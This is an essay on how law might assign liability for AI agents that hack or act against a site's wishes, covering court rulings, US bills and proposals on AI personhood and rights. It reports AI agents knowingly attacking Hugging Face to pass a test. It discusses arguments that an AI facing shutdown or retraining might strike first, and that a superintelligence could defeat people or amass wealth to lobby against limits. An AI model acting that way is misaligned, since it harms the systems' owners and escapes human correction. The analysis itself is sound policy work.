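The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered whether it applied to Perplexity, whose browser includes an AI assistant that shops on Amazon for its users against Amazon's wishes. The court held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the shopper, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

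The decision is narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that it depended on the product's design, in which the user's own browser, rather than Perplexity's servers, exchanged data with Amazon. The shopper had also asked for the visit. By contrast, the retailer never asked its agent to enter the printer's system, so treating the agent as the retailer's tool would establish who gained access but not that anyone intended to. No court has yet decided how to establish intent in such a case.

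FBI Director Kash Patel has suggested that the bureau would pursue only people who build models to commit crimes, which would exclude both companies here. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would cover the companies. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would apply to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards.

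### Duties without rights

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and stopping them from owning property, running companies or marrying. The Idaho and Utah laws prevent a company from arguing that its agent is a legal person, but they don't settle whether the retailer or the developer should pay the printer.

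An AI could have legal duties without being a legal person. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties on AI agents but give them no rights. Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break important laws even when users tell them to. A court could then find that the retailer's agent had broken the law without identifying a person who intended to break it, and people or companies would still face the consequences.

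Such a duty would influence an agent only if training made the agent obey it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that what they were doing was unethical and did it anyway. The proposal is therefore more useful as a standard for developers to meet and for courts to judge them by than as a deterrent to the AI.

### Would limited rights make AI more cooperative?

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that, to keep humans safe, AI systems with goals of their own should have the rights to hold property, make contracts and sue for damages. They reason that an AI whose goals conflict with ours may expect people to switch it off or retrain it, which gives it a reason to act against them first, and that people who expect this have a reason to act against the AI before it does.

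Here is an example of the argument with invented numbers. If both sides keep the peace, each gets 3 points a year. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. If they meet only once, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. But suppose they can trade every year, and any attack ends the trade and leaves each side with 1 point a year from then on. Over five years, each side earns 15 points if both keep the peace, while a side that attacks alone in the first year earns 5 + 4 × 1, or 9. Property and contract rights matter because an AI that can't keep what it earns has much less to gain from future trade.

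The argument assumes that the AI cares about what it could buy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models worked no harder when winning would fund an outcome they ranked highly. The argument also assumes that neither side can win outright. A superintelligence that could defeat people and then take 5 points every year would earn 25 points over five years, so trade would no longer give it a reason to keep the peace.

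*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Joel Leibo and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies grant to solve practical problems. It argues that lawmakers can grant parts of the bundle separately, so they don't have to choose between full personhood and none. Maritime law already does something similar with ships. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or unknown, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim.

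An AI agent could similarly have a registered identity and a deposit from which victims could collect, without any right to vote, speak freely or stay switched on. The printer doesn't need this because it can find the retailer. Registration and a deposit would help if the agent ran on rented servers and nobody knew who had started it, but someone who wanted to stay hidden would be unlikely to register an agent or pay a deposit.

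### Shedding liability and gathering wealth

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that people could use artificial legal persons to escape their own obligations. If the retailer could make its agent a legal person with €1,000 in the bank, the printer might recover only €1,000 of its €200,000 claim. Lawmakers could require insurance or keep the owner liable as well. But if the owner remains liable for everything, making the agent a legal person gives victims little extra protection.

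Property rights would also let AI systems accumulate wealth. An AI doesn't retire and has no heirs to divide its estate, so it could leave its money invested for a century. At 7% a year, €1 million would grow to about €868 million in that time. If AI systems could also copy themselves and trade faster than people, they might come to own a large share of the economy, and they could spend the money on lobbying or on computing power to run more copies. Lawmakers could limit what an AI may own, but wealthy AI systems would have a reason to oppose those limits and the money to lobby against them.

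Bans on AI personhood don't fully prevent software from controlling a legal person. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that under existing American company law, someone could set up a company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw, leaving the program in effective control of the company. The Ohio bill's ban on AI systems running companies addresses this more directly than a ban on personhood alone.

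### A tool for liability and an agent for safety

The law can treat AI as a tool when it assigns liability and as an agent when it sets safety rules. Hawley already does both. He wants courts to treat AI agents as products when assigning responsibility for harm, and his bill with Murphy is about software that hacks without instructions.

Other bills are also written on the assumption that agents act independently. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). His draft would create a federal registry of trusted agents. Providers would have to keep records that users can review in real time, and an agent could not pass its authority to another agent without the user's specific consent, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. A House bill would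 have NIST, the US standards agency, write standards to help companies identify the agents on their networks and who is behind them. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these standards as voluntary for most organisations. These duties fall on companies, but they would make little sense for ordinary software such as a spreadsheet.

The two approaches also support each other. If a retailer has to restrict and record what its agent does because agents sometimes break into systems, it can hardly argue that a break-in was unforeseeable. The printer could also use the retailer's records as evidence.

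The combination still leaves the printer without compensation if both companies were careful. Lawmakers could fix this by making the company that runs an agent liable for its break-ins, as an employer would be for a clerk's. That company could then recover the money from the developer if the agent was defective. Small businesses would need insurance, and some would use agents less. This rule seems fairer than leaving the loss with a printer that never chose to use the agent.

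Compensation rules alone are not enough for the largest risks. A developer with €10 billion can lose no more than that, even if its system causes €1 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent such a disaster. Governments would have to set conditions for systems that could cause this much damage before anyone runs them.
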